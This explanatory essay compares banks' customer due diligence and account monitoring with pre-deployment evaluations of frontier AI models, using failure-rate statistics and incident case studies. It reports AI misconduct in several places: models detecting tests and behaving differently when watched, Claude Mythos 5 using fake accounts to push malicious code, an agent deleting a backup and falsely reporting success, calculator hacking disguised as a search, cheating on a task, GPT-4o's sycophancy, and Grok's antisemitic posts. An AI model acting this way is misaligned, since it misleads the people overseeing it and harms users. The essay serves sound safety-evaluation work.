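# Why Passing a Pre-Deployment Evaluation Should Not Settle Trust in an AI System

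## Customer checks in banks and pre-deployment tests of AI

Before a company decides whether to release a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), it runs a pre-deployment evaluation. This is a set of tests that cover what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards hold against people who try to get around them.

A bank makes a similar decision when someone asks to open an account. It finds out who the applicant is and what the account is for, then accepts or refuses. Even after accepting, the bank has to keep watching the account for as long as it stays open and tell the authorities if it suspects a crime. AI developers also watch their released models, but there is much less agreement about what they should look for and whom they should tell.

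### What a bank learns when an account opens

Most of these checks exist to stop money laundering, which means making the proceeds of crime look legal. *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), lists three usual steps. Criminals slip the money into the financial system, move it around to confuse anyone tracing it, and finally fold it into transactions that look ordinary. They do all of this with accounts they already have, so none of it has happened in a new account on the day it opens.

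On that day, the bank can begin customer due diligence, which means identifying the customer, understanding the purpose of the account and keeping that information current. To identify a person, the bank needs a name and documents that support it. For a company, the bank must also identify the beneficial owners, the people who own or control it. Under the US rules, which FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) restates, these are anyone who owns 25 percent or more of the company and one person with significant responsibility for running it. The bank collects each one's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number (or, for people from abroad, another permitted number).

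The bank asks for more information from customers who seem riskier, as described in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the examination manual of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of US bank supervisors. For a low-risk customer, the bank may learn enough from the type of account. From a riskier business, it might want financial statements, the source of the business's funds, the names of its major customers and the volume of domestic and international payments it expects to make. The bank uses the answers to build a risk profile, which later serves as a baseline of the customer's normal activity for spotting unusual activity.

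Suppose a bakery opens an account and tells the bank to expect card payments and a few thousand dollars in cash each week. The bank confirms that the bakery exists and verifies the owner's identity. Six months later, the account starts to receive large wire transfers from companies abroad and to send the money on the same day. Perhaps the owner has sold the business, or fallen into debt and agreed to do someone a favour, or planned this from the start. The opening file would look the same in all three cases. The bank can still use the file to recognise that the transfers are unusual for this bakery, but only if someone is monitoring the account.

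Banks also rely partly on the customer's word. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) allows a bank to accept the ownership information that a company supplies unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on it. A determined applicant can prepare for the questions. In *Money laundering and AML compliance*, the finance writer Patrick McKenzie describes how the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research moved money through the Japanese banking system when regulators had told banks there to be very wary of cryptocurrency businesses. Alameda recruited a Japanese national as director of a Japanese company, since banks regard both as lower risk, and found a regional bank with weak controls. It then moved tens of millions of dollars a day. The case shows how an applicant can choose features that make a check easier to pass, but McKenzie blames the bank's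 controls as well as the firm's ingenuity, so it does not show that a good entry check would have failed.

The premise of the FFIEC's manual is that any customer's account may be used for illicit purposes, so accepting a customer never means that the bank has found the customer safe.

### How US law came to require monitoring

American rules covered transactions from the beginning, not only after banks had discovered the limits of the entry check. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000, identify the people making them and keep records that investigators could follow. In 1986 Congress made money laundering a federal crime. A 1992 act introduced the suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report that a bank must send to the authorities when it suspects crime. FinCEN's *BSA Timeline* describes the act as a response to investigators' need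 for more information.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 tightened the procedures for identifying customers and extended the duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme to all financial institutions. Even then, banks did not have to identify the people who owned or controlled a company that held an account. That requirement began in May 2018, when banks had to start complying with FinCEN's 2016 due diligence rule.

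The 2016 rule named four elements of due diligence:

- identifying and verifying the customer;
- identifying and verifying the beneficial owners of a company;
- understanding the nature and purpose of the relationship, so as to build the risk profile;
- ongoing monitoring, to report suspicious transactions and, according to risk, to keep customer information up to date.

Only the requirement about owners was wholly new. FinCEN reasoned that the last two elements, which the rule made explicit, had been implicit all along, since a bank can hardly report suspicious activity without some idea of what is normal and some way to notice what is not. Due diligence has since become known as the "fifth pillar" of a bank's programme. The phrase recurs in the Federal Register's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), an April proposal to revise the programme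 rules.

The 2016 rule made monitoring explicit, but FinCEN did not show that monitoring works. It wrote that it could not quantify the rule's benefits, and instead calculated that a 0.6 percent reduction in illicit activity would be enough to cover the cost.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard for what countries should require of their banks. Recommendation 10 of FATF (2012), in its 2025 edition, bans anonymous accounts and lists four due diligence measures that closely match the American ones. The fourth is to scrutinise transactions "throughout the course of that relationship" to check that they fit what the bank knows of the customer. A bank that cannot complete the measures should refuse the account or end the relationship, and should consider reporting the customer. Under Recommendation 20, a bank that suspects, or has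 reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds come from crime must promptly report this to the country's financial intelligence unit, the national body that receives and analyses such reports (FinCEN in the United States). FATF last amended the Recommendations in June 2026.

### Checking identity more often is not monitoring

Before a recent change, the American rule from 2016 required banks to check a company's owners whenever it opened an account, so a company that opened five accounts in a week was checked five times. FinCEN originally defended the requirement by arguing that a new account was a convenient time to get current information. Guidance from 2018 relaxed the rule by letting the customer confirm that its earlier answers still held, but banks continued to complain.

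On February 13, 2026, FinCEN issued an order that lets banks limit owner checks to three situations: when a company opens its first account, when the bank later learns of facts that cast doubt on the information it holds, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for a check. The duty to monitor transactions and report suspicions is unchanged. On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed adding this relief to the rule itself. FDIC (2026), the agency that insures US bank deposits, welcomed the proposal because it would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes collecting the same information repeatedly as having little value and causing much customer friction. The proposal also contains two more contentious changes, on immigration status and on which taxpayer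 numbers banks may accept. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

The relief was granted because opening another account is little evidence that a company has changed hands. A sudden, unexplained rise in payments is better evidence, and the 2016 rule already required a bank to update its information when it noticed such a change. Banks have no general duty to update customer files on a schedule.

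We should not read too much into the change, because FinCEN conceded that the repeated checks may turn up useful information and justified the order partly by a presidential policy of cutting the cost of regulation. But a bank could verify the same owners every week and still miss what passes through the account, and it could drop the repeated checks without watching the account any less. Similarly, a developer that reran the same tests every month on an unchanged model would mostly confirm its earlier results and would learn nothing about what the model had been doing for users in the meantime.

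### What developers test before release

Pre-deployment evaluations vary from company to company, but three kinds of test are common. To measure dangerous abilities, evaluators might place the model in a mock computer network and see how far it can break in, or ask it to solve laboratory problems that a trained biologist would find hard. They often switch off the safeguards for these tests to find out the most the model can do. To study behaviour, they stage situations in which the model could deceive someone, cheat at a task or exceed its permissions, and they record what it does. To test safeguards, they act as attackers and count how often they can get help that the model should refuse or its filters should block.

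The developer's own staff do most pre-deployment testing. Outside companies, academic specialists and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test some models, usually with the access and time the developer gives them.

Several large AI developers have published frameworks that set out in advance which abilities would call for which safeguards. Developers have largely written these requirements themselves, whereas a bank's requirements for accepting customers come from law. Staff compare the test results with the frameworks' thresholds, and the company's leaders then decide whether to release the model, add protections first, offer it only to selected customers or hold it back. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary risk management as following the same outline: identify what could go wrong, estimate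 how likely and how severe it is, compare the estimate with criteria fixed beforehand, and reduce the risk until it is acceptable. The paper also finds that the practices emerging at AI companies often fit badly with established risk management frameworks, and that the science lacks stable consensus.

At release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests, the results, the intended uses and the known limitations. It is the closest AI equivalent to the file a bank opens on a new customer, but it provides a weaker baseline for later monitoring. A bank knows roughly what a bakery's account should look like, whereas a general-purpose model has no such narrow range of expected activity, because what it can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and which other systems it interacts with. Ziosi and colleagues also note that developers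 have adopted such documents unevenly, that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

The AI test is stronger in another respect, because evaluators repeatedly give a model opportunities to misbehave and observe what it does, whereas banks don't test applicants this way. A pass therefore provides evidence about conduct that an account-opening file lacks. However, the situations are staged, and the model may recognise this.

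Most risk management standards also include monitoring and review, which run alongside all the other stages. Ziosi and colleagues left these out of their survey to keep it manageable.

### Watching the model and watching its users

Once a model is in use, a developer can monitor both the user and the model. A user might spend a week getting help with pieces of a ransomware program, each harmless enough by itself, while the model may be working as its makers intended. The model can also be at fault when the user has done nothing wrong. For example, a company might ask an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to tidy up some files, and the agent might delete a backup that nobody mentioned and then report that all went well.

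A user of an AI system is clearly comparable to a bank's customer, and the model is probably most comparable to an employee. According to McKenzie, a substantial part of a bank compliance department's job is monitoring the bank's own staff, because an employee may have personal reasons to help a customer launder money even when the bank would rather not. McKenzie does not discuss AI, but a deployed model is in much the same position. It works on customers' behalf using access the institution has given it, and it can do damage either by misbehaving unprompted or by being too willing to help the wrong customer.

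This makes the comparison between evaluations and account opening loose. They are similar in timing and purpose, since in both cases an institution decides whether to let something in based on what it can learn beforehand. But if the model is more like an employee than a customer, its evaluation is closer to vetting before a hire. Checks on the model's users are separate and often slight, since many people start using a chatbot with little more than an email address. Safeguard tests give some idea of how a model will respond to a malicious user, but they cannot show how many such users there will be or what they will try.

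If a user gives an agent a vague instruction and the agent carries it out recklessly, a reviewer needs to see both the request and the agent's actions to judge who was at fault. When a developer uses a model only inside the company, there may be no outside users to watch, so monitoring has to focus on the model.

A pass is evidence about one version of a model, on one date, under the conditions of the test. Developers, customers and regulators still have to decide what it justifies believing about the model's later conduct, and for how long. American banking rules let a bank rely on what it learned about a customer at the start until it comes across a reason to doubt it. This is reasonable only because the law also requires the bank to keep looking for such reasons.

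## What a passed evaluation shows

Suppose evaluators run 10,000 tests for some harmful behaviour and the model never shows it. The model could still behave this way after deployment, because a model that misbehaves on average once in every 20,000 uses would pass all 10,000 tests about 60 percent of the time.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the model fails any one test. If the tests are independent, the probability that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that still fits reasonably well with a clean run, set this probability to 5 percent:

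(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3, and therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in n independent tests, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test.

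After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03 percent, which would mean 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot rule out 30,000. Evaluators would need 300 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses. Test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

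The bound is also higher if the tests are repetitive or the grader misses failures. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 50 questions might be worth little more than 50 tests, for which the bound is 6 percent. If the grader (usually another AI model) misses half of the failures, the bound doubles.

OpenAI tests its models on difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. On the prompts about extremism, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had a failure rate of 0.0 percent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that their failure rates in real use were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies, respectively. These rates are low, and the test was too small to detect either the failures or the increase.

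### Forecasting failures that the tests did not find

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted to learn more from a small test set. Instead of recording only whether a query produced a harmful answer, they estimated the probability that it would, which they call the query's elicitation probability. If a model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000, an evaluator who tries it once will almost always record a pass. But the query's elicitation probability is 0.1 percent, so a persistent attacker can eventually get a harmful answer by repeating it.

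Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and larger samples contain worse ones. The researchers found that if p is the elicitation probability of the worst query in a set of n, the score −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with log n. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test set, then extended it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose, for example, that the worst query out of 100 gets a harmful answer once in a million tries (10^−6), and the worst out of 1,000 once in 10,000 tries (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query out of 10,000 will get a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst out of 100,000 about once in 60. The forecast is alarming even though nobody has seen a harmful answer yet.

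To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They treated small samples as the evaluation and much larger samples as the deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72 percent of their forecasts for the worst query were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

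A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast within it is still useful when the alternative is a test with no failures and a ceiling of 3/n. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because checking whether full answers were useful would have taken far more resources. A smaller experiment with full answers also gave accurate forecasts. No forecast reached further than a thousand times the size of the test set, and real deployments can be far larger.

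Later work has concentrated on a different weakness, the assumption by Jones and colleagues that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of requests in the same proportions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new applications for it. They suggest also running the forecasts during deployment, when real queries would keep correcting them.

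### When the tests do not resemble real use

The rule of three needs the same assumption. If real use includes situations that the tests leave out, a clean run puts no bound on how often the system fails in them.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations cover the failures someone anticipated, and that real use also produces others. For example, GPT-5.1 developed a habit, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, of using its web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this to the user as a search. OpenAI was not tracking this behaviour at the time, so the model could have had a perfect score on every existing test and still done it.

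A system may also fail far more often in a test than in ordinary use, because evaluators often choose prompts that are difficult. This is sensible when the aim is to find failures, but it makes the results a poor guide to how common those failures will be.

A test for a dangerous ability can prove that a model has it, but when the model fails at the task, the evaluators may just not have known how to bring the ability out. If a model fails to break into a mock network, for example, they have learned that it could not do so with the prompts, tools and time they had. An outsider with better tools may get more out of the same model.

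Evaluators can try harder to draw out a behaviour, for instance by searching automatically for prompts that produce it or by giving the model extra training. Jones and colleagues warn that automated searches can miss a behaviour by looking in the wrong place, and can also find failures so rare that no user would encounter them. All of these methods become less reliable if the model detects that it is being tested and suppresses the behaviour.

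### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Researchers measured it in several ways in 2026, and the figures are easy to confuse.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That figure includes every run in which the possibility came up, whether or not the model decided it was in a test or behaved differently as a result. If Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility just as often in its real work, doing so would not help it tell tests from real use.

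Anthropic's own measure for Mythos 5.2 is stricter. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes it from the model's system card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models.

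Cheema objects that even this leaves out how the choices changed and by how much. A model that suspects it is being tested might be more careful than usual, or it might think nobody can get hurt and take a risk it would avoid in real life.

Testing whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being evaluated requires changing what it believes while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment of this kind. It used a task designed to tempt models into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the environment "measures agent behaviour". Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 percent to 7 percent, but its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57 percent to 53 percent. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.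 Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test even without the line, in which case the 34 percent rate would not show how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are in an evaluation, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

### Why awareness weakens a pass

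Apollo Research (2026) describes the concern that a model able to deceive and to recognise tests could look harmless in an evaluation and act differently after release. Recognising a test does not show that a model is deceptive, since honest models can do so too, but it makes deceptive and honest models harder to tell apart.

For example, suppose that before testing, the evaluators think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is two-faced, meaning it behaves badly whenever it thinks nobody is checking. Suppose also that a well-behaved model always passes the test, while a two-faced model that cannot recognise the test passes only 5 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is two-faced falls from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent, which is very reassuring.

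Now suppose a two-faced model would recognise the test nine times out of ten, and behave well whenever it did. It would pass about 90 percent of the time, nearly as often as a well-behaved model. After a pass, the chance that the model is two-faced is still about 9 percent. The evaluators have learned almost nothing, but they have no reason to be more suspicious than before.

During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but may not if the models behaved better because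 they knew they were being tested.

Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but UK AISI's investigators found its justifications invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. A model that is sometimes wrong about being in a test could make the same mistake with real people after release.

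### Testing on replayed conversations

One response is to make the tests look like real use. OpenAI does this with a method it calls deployment simulation. Its researchers take recent conversations from users who allow the company to use their data, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Automated graders look for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new ones. The researchers use the resulting rates of misbehaviour as forecasts, which they can check against real traffic after release.

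The model largely failed to distinguish the replayed conversations from real ones. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and evaluations, it labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as evaluations, 5.1 percent of replayed ones, and between 99 and 100 percent of traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it mostly recognised the traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. The experiment measured whether the model could identify a test when asked, not how often it considers the possibility unprompted.

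The simulation predicted change better than OpenAI's difficult prompts did. Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the simulation's median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

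But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. Many of the rates had hardly changed. The simulation came closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories with larger changes. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, where it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might fix.

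The team also revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before any of them had looked at the outcomes. The published results are therefore a fair test of the method, but they don't quite show what OpenAI could have known on release day.

The conversations came only from ChatGPT, and the researchers left out business accounts and software that calls the model directly. A realistic test of an AI agent might require the new model to edit files or send messages on live systems, where it could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of past tool use, a model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones did little better than chance.

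Outside evaluators do not have OpenAI's private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The results were still informative, so an outsider could use the method to roughly check a developer's claims.

A large simulation can still miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happened once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10 percent chance of including such a failure.

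Researchers also have to notice the failures that occur. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real replies and found no new types of misbehaviour. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.0004 percent on how often an unseen type occurs. They claimed a looser bound of about 0.003 percent because they assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for several new behaviours at once.

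Replay has a more basic limit because old conversations show what people asked of an older model. A more capable model may attract requests nobody made before, and the system around it may change after release.

### The case for testing before release

By the same arithmetic, a model that fails once in 100 uses has practically no chance of passing 10,000 independent tests, and one that fails once in 1,000 has about one chance in 22,000. Evaluators can therefore catch common failures before users encounter them, and the developer can fix them or hold the model back.

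Evaluators can also concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose one use in 10,000 is a request for help with a particular weapon. A random sample of 10,000 uses would contain about one such request. If evaluators run all 10,000 tests on these requests and see no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 0.03 percent, but it now applies only to those requests. Out of 100 million uses, 10,000 would be such requests, and the model would fail on at most about three of them. This works only if the test requests resemble those of real attackers, who may be more inventive than the evaluators. Still, it shows why OpenAI describes deployment simulation as a complement to adversarial testing, not a replacement for it.

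Monitoring after release often detects problems only once they have occurred, which may be acceptable if the harm is small or reversible. If a model gives bad advice about spreadsheets, the developer can correct it next week. But if it gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, that person will still have them after the developer closes the account. Because the first failure may be the one that matters for harms like this, a check before release is worth having even if it misses some dangerous models.

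The case is even stronger when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. Once other people have downloaded the weights, they can run their own copies, remove the safeguards and share the result. The developer cannot recall those copies or monitor what they do. Unless the people running the copies choose to monitor them, the tests before release may be the only check on the model.

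## How an AI system changes after it has passed

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it after it passes an evaluation. The chatbot people use in June may behave differently from the one evaluators tested in March, even if it has the same name, because the developer has retrained the model, rewritten its instructions or connected it to new tools. Its behaviour can also change while the software stays the same, if different people start to use it.

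### What can change

The most obvious change is an update to the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year or so after its launch in May 2024. Each involved further training.

A developer can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, without changing the model itself. This takes minutes, so a company may treat an edit much more casually than a new release.

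Fine-tuning is extra training on a smaller set of examples, and a developer's customers often do it themselves. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model on 5,000 of its past replies to policyholders. If the insurer agreed to what the policyholder wanted in nearly all of those replies, the model may become less likely to refuse any request, including those its developer had trained it to refuse. The developer tested the model before this training, and the insurer may test only whether the model writes good letters about insurance.

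New tools can let a model act on its mistakes. If a model only drafts emails, someone will probably notice a foolish one before sending it, but if the model can send emails itself, a foolish one may go out unnoticed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, similarly notes in a guide for its examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

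Memory lets a chatbot carry information from one conversation to the next, so a reply may depend on months of history that no test conversation contained.

The way people use a system can change too. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. A model that agrees too readily does little harm to someone polishing a cover letter, but it could do serious harm to someone who wants to stop taking their medication.

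People who misuse a model also learn from each other. Suppose evaluators try 1,000 attack prompts and one gets through, a success rate of 0.1 percent. Someone posts that prompt on a forum, and soon half of all attackers are using it. If it works every time, the success rate is now about 50 percent, although the model hasn't changed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new attacks or better scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it plan and use tools) can call for new safeguards even when the model's abilities stay the same.

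### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, and it completed the rollout the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

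In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

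Before the launch, OpenAI ran four kinds of checks:

- Automated tests covered subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off.
- Safety tests focused mostly on malicious users and on high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. A bad result here could block a launch, whereas OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress.
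- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one. They seemed to like it.

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company therefore had to decide whether a few testers' misgivings justified holding back an update that had scored well. It released the update, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

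The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the vibe checks. He has a good case, because the A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings as evidence that the model was good. A short trial also shows whether people enjoy an answer at the time, but little about whether months of flattery are good for them.

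OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

After the April update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its automated and A/B tests, and check more carefully whether models follow its published principles. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it now promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

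A good test for sycophancy might have caught this problem. But GPT-4o's record from almost a year of use gave users little protection once OpenAI changed the model.

### The Grok episode of July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic replies, sometimes without prompting, as described in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It also called itself "MechaHitler". Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

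xAI had changed Grok's instructions twice in the preceding days. Over the July 4 weekend, it updated the public system prompt to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. The Decoder quotes the rest of the line, "as long as they are well substantiated". xAI removed it on the night of July 8.

However, xAI blamed a different change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code that feeds into Grok brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. They told Grok to tell it like it is, not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, Grok followed these instructions by joining in.

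xAI is the only source for the claim that the old instructions mattered more than the weekend edit. Czopek adds that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too. None of the instructions mentioned Jews or Hitler. A reviewer might easily have approved instructions to sound human and match the tone of a conversation, which became dangerous when Grok applied them to extremist posts.

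xAI identified the three lines through ablations, experiments in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what changes. The company might have found the problem beforehand by running the new instructions on a few hundred threads, some of them hateful. But by its own account, the lines returned unexpectedly through a code update. A policy of testing whenever someone edits the system prompt might not have caught this, because nobody had set out to edit it. The policy would have to cover any change in the full text that reaches the model, whatever the cause.

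Two months earlier, Grok had inserted false claims about attacks on white South Africans into unrelated conversations, and xAI had blamed an employee who bypassed its code review. After the July episode, xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), US lawmakers asked the company to explain its pre-deployment testing.

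### When banks look again at a customer

Banks face the same question of when an old check has stopped being good enough. They have three common ways to decide.

Under periodic review, a bank reopens each customer's file on a schedule, often every year for high-risk customers and every three to five years for low-risk ones. Event-driven review starts when the bank learns of something that might matter, such as a new owner, a fraud charge in the news or an unexplained jump in payments. "Perpetual" review is a form of event-driven review in which software keeps comparing the file with company registers, sanctions lists, news reports and the account's activity, and alerts staff when something important changes.

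Suppose the owner of a bakery sells it to money launderers two months after its last annual review, leaving ten months until the next one. If changes happen at random times, the average delay before a scheduled review is half the interval between reviews, or 18 months on a three-year schedule. An event-driven review could start within days if the new owners notify the bank or the payments look strange. A perpetual review system could also detect the sale in a public register, but not if the buyers kept the old owner's name on the paperwork. A scheduled review might still find the problem, because it takes place even if nobody has noticed a signal.

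Scheduled reviews are far too slow to be the main safeguard for AI systems. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every two or three months, so an annual review would have skipped most versions. The GPT-4o and Grok episodes each ended within a week. Developers have an advantage over banks because they make many of the important changes themselves and can test each one before it takes effect. They get no advance warning when users or attackers change, so they have to monitor the system in use to find out.

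### The rules for banks' own models

Banks use statistical models for tasks such as deciding who gets a loan and spotting fraud, and US supervisors have long expected them to keep checking these models. In guidance issued jointly with the Federal Reserve, OCC (2011) told banks to validate a model before using it, with a rigour that matched the risk, and to start monitoring it as soon as it entered use. Banks were to watch for changes in products, clients or markets that might make the model unreliable, and to compare its predictions with what happened. If staff often overruled the model, that was a sign it might need revision.

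The guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year and for new validation after any material change. It also called for banks to let only approved people alter the code and to log every change. Controls like these address the kind of failure that xAI reported in both of its Grok episodes.

Another warning in the 2011 guidance fits the GPT-4o episode well. People who use a model are less likely to challenge results that benefit them, and may wrongly take favourable results as a sign of low risk. Banks were therefore expected to seek criticism from people outside the business line that used the model.

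Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) explain in *Model Validation Practice in Banking* that even a correct model can cause harm if a bank uses it in conditions it was not designed for. They recommend monitoring for two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a bank that has always lent to salaried workers starts lending to freelancers. In concept drift, the same inputs predict different outcomes. For instance, a missed payment may be a weaker sign of credit risk during a month when the payment system keeps failing.

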